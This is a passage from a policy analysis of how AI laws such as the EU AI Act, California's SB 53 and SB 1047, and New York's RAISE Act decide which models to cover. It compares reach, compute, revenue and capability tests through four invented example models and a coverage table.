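Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model. The AI Act already lists it among the Commission's criteria for designation, and presumes that a model has a high impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another Joint Research Centre study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, discusses how to use reach.

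The argument for using reach is that a small fault can do a lot of harm if enough people rely on the model. Suppose two models each give harmful medical advice in one of every million conversations. The one with 10,000 conversations a day would do so about once every three months, and the one with 500 million a day would do so 500 times a day. The two models could have the same training compute and the same test results.

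The number of users is a much less useful criterion for addressing deliberate misuse. One person with a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster, and a tool for designing pathogens might have only a few hundred users, nearly all of them scientists. The number of users also becomes known only after release, usually once the model is already popular.

Counting business users can misrepresent a model's reach. Suppose 12,000 small shops use one model and 9,000 businesses use another, including a phone maker that has built it into 300 million phones. Only the first model meets the presumption, though the second reaches far more people. Counting end users would fix this, but the developer may not know how many customers the phone maker has.

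The developer of an open model may have no reliable count of its use, because someone can download the model once and run it on thousands of machines, or never run it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments would need some other way to monitor the market. They add that the kind of use matters as well as the amount, because a model that helps decide who gets a job or a loan affects people's lives more than one that suggests recipes.

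### Why the California experts advise against compute alone

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of a rule. If lawmakers want to protect startups, revenue or the number of employees makes sense. They should look at tests for the relevant abilities if they want to prevent misuse, and at reach if they are worried about disruption to society.

No single measure serves all three purposes, so the experts advise against using training compute or any other measure of cost on its own. Training compute doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how people use it. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. Distillation, synthetic data and long reasoning at the time of use have also made the total harder to interpret. But the experts consider compute the most attractive measure of cost. They think that if lawmakers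 use it at all, it may work best as a first filter, the role that Heim and Koessler also give it.

A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its tests. Each added test makes the law narrower if all of them must be met, and broader if any one is enough. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both the 10^26-operation threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Under the AI Act, one test is enough, so the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities or reach even when its compute is below the threshold.

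Covering only models that meet every test suits a state that has few regulatory staff and wants to spare small companies. However good the other tests are, this approach leaves out dangerous models below the compute threshold. Covering models that meet any one test can include them, but it gives developers less certainty and the regulator more work.

Incident reports could help a regulator decide which smaller models to examine. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. The three state laws let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but they define such an incident as an event involving a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. Neither arrangement covers a serious incident with a model from a company that has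 never trained a frontier model.

### Four cases

Four invented examples show how the tests differ:

- A company with $10 billion in revenue trains a closed frontier model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has 50,000 business customers in the EU.
- A company with $200 million in revenue trains an open-weight language model with 4 × 10^24 operations. The model matches the leading models of six months earlier.
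- A non-profit institute in the United States trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, entirely on DNA sequences, and publishes its parameters. A few hundred laboratories use it.
- A firm with $5 million in revenue and 300 customers uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

The table treats each law as if it were in force today. The last column shows whether the firm that does the fine-tuning has duties.

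| Test | Closed frontier model | Open model | DNA model | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption above 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US executive order of 2023 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as passed | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Covered, with the heaviest duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
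| Company's spending on AI research | Covered | Covered only if the limit is low | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| General ability close to the leaders | Covered | Depends on whether six months behind counts as close | Not covered | Covered if the fine-tuned model keeps up |
| Tests for particular dangers | Covered if the tests find one | Covered if the tests find one | Covered if the tests include biological design and find a danger | Covered if the tests find one |
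| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Covered | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered |

Almost every test covers closed frontier models, so the choice of test makes little difference for them, though compute has the advantage of giving the earliest warning.

For the open model, the tests for particular dangers are the most useful, but they have to be run before release, when the regulator may not know that the model exists. Requiring developers to run a short set of standard tests before publishing any language model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations would solve this timing problem. The requirement would also cover many harmless models, so it would be reasonable only if the tests were cheap.

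Covering the DNA model requires a rule written for biology. The executive order had one, but its compute threshold doesn't clearly separate hazardous models from harmless ones. A test of a model's ability to do biological design would be more relevant, but its developers would have to avoid publishing instructions for making pathogens.

The fine-tuning firm is the hardest to regulate directly, because thousands of firms do similar work and most of the ability comes from the original model. It makes more sense to require the original developer, as SB 1047 would have, to test what cheap modifications can bring out before it releases the model. But if the firm trains the model on hazardous data that the developer left out, the result may be more dangerous than anything the developer tested. Of the tests in the table, only a test for that specific danger is likely to reveal it.
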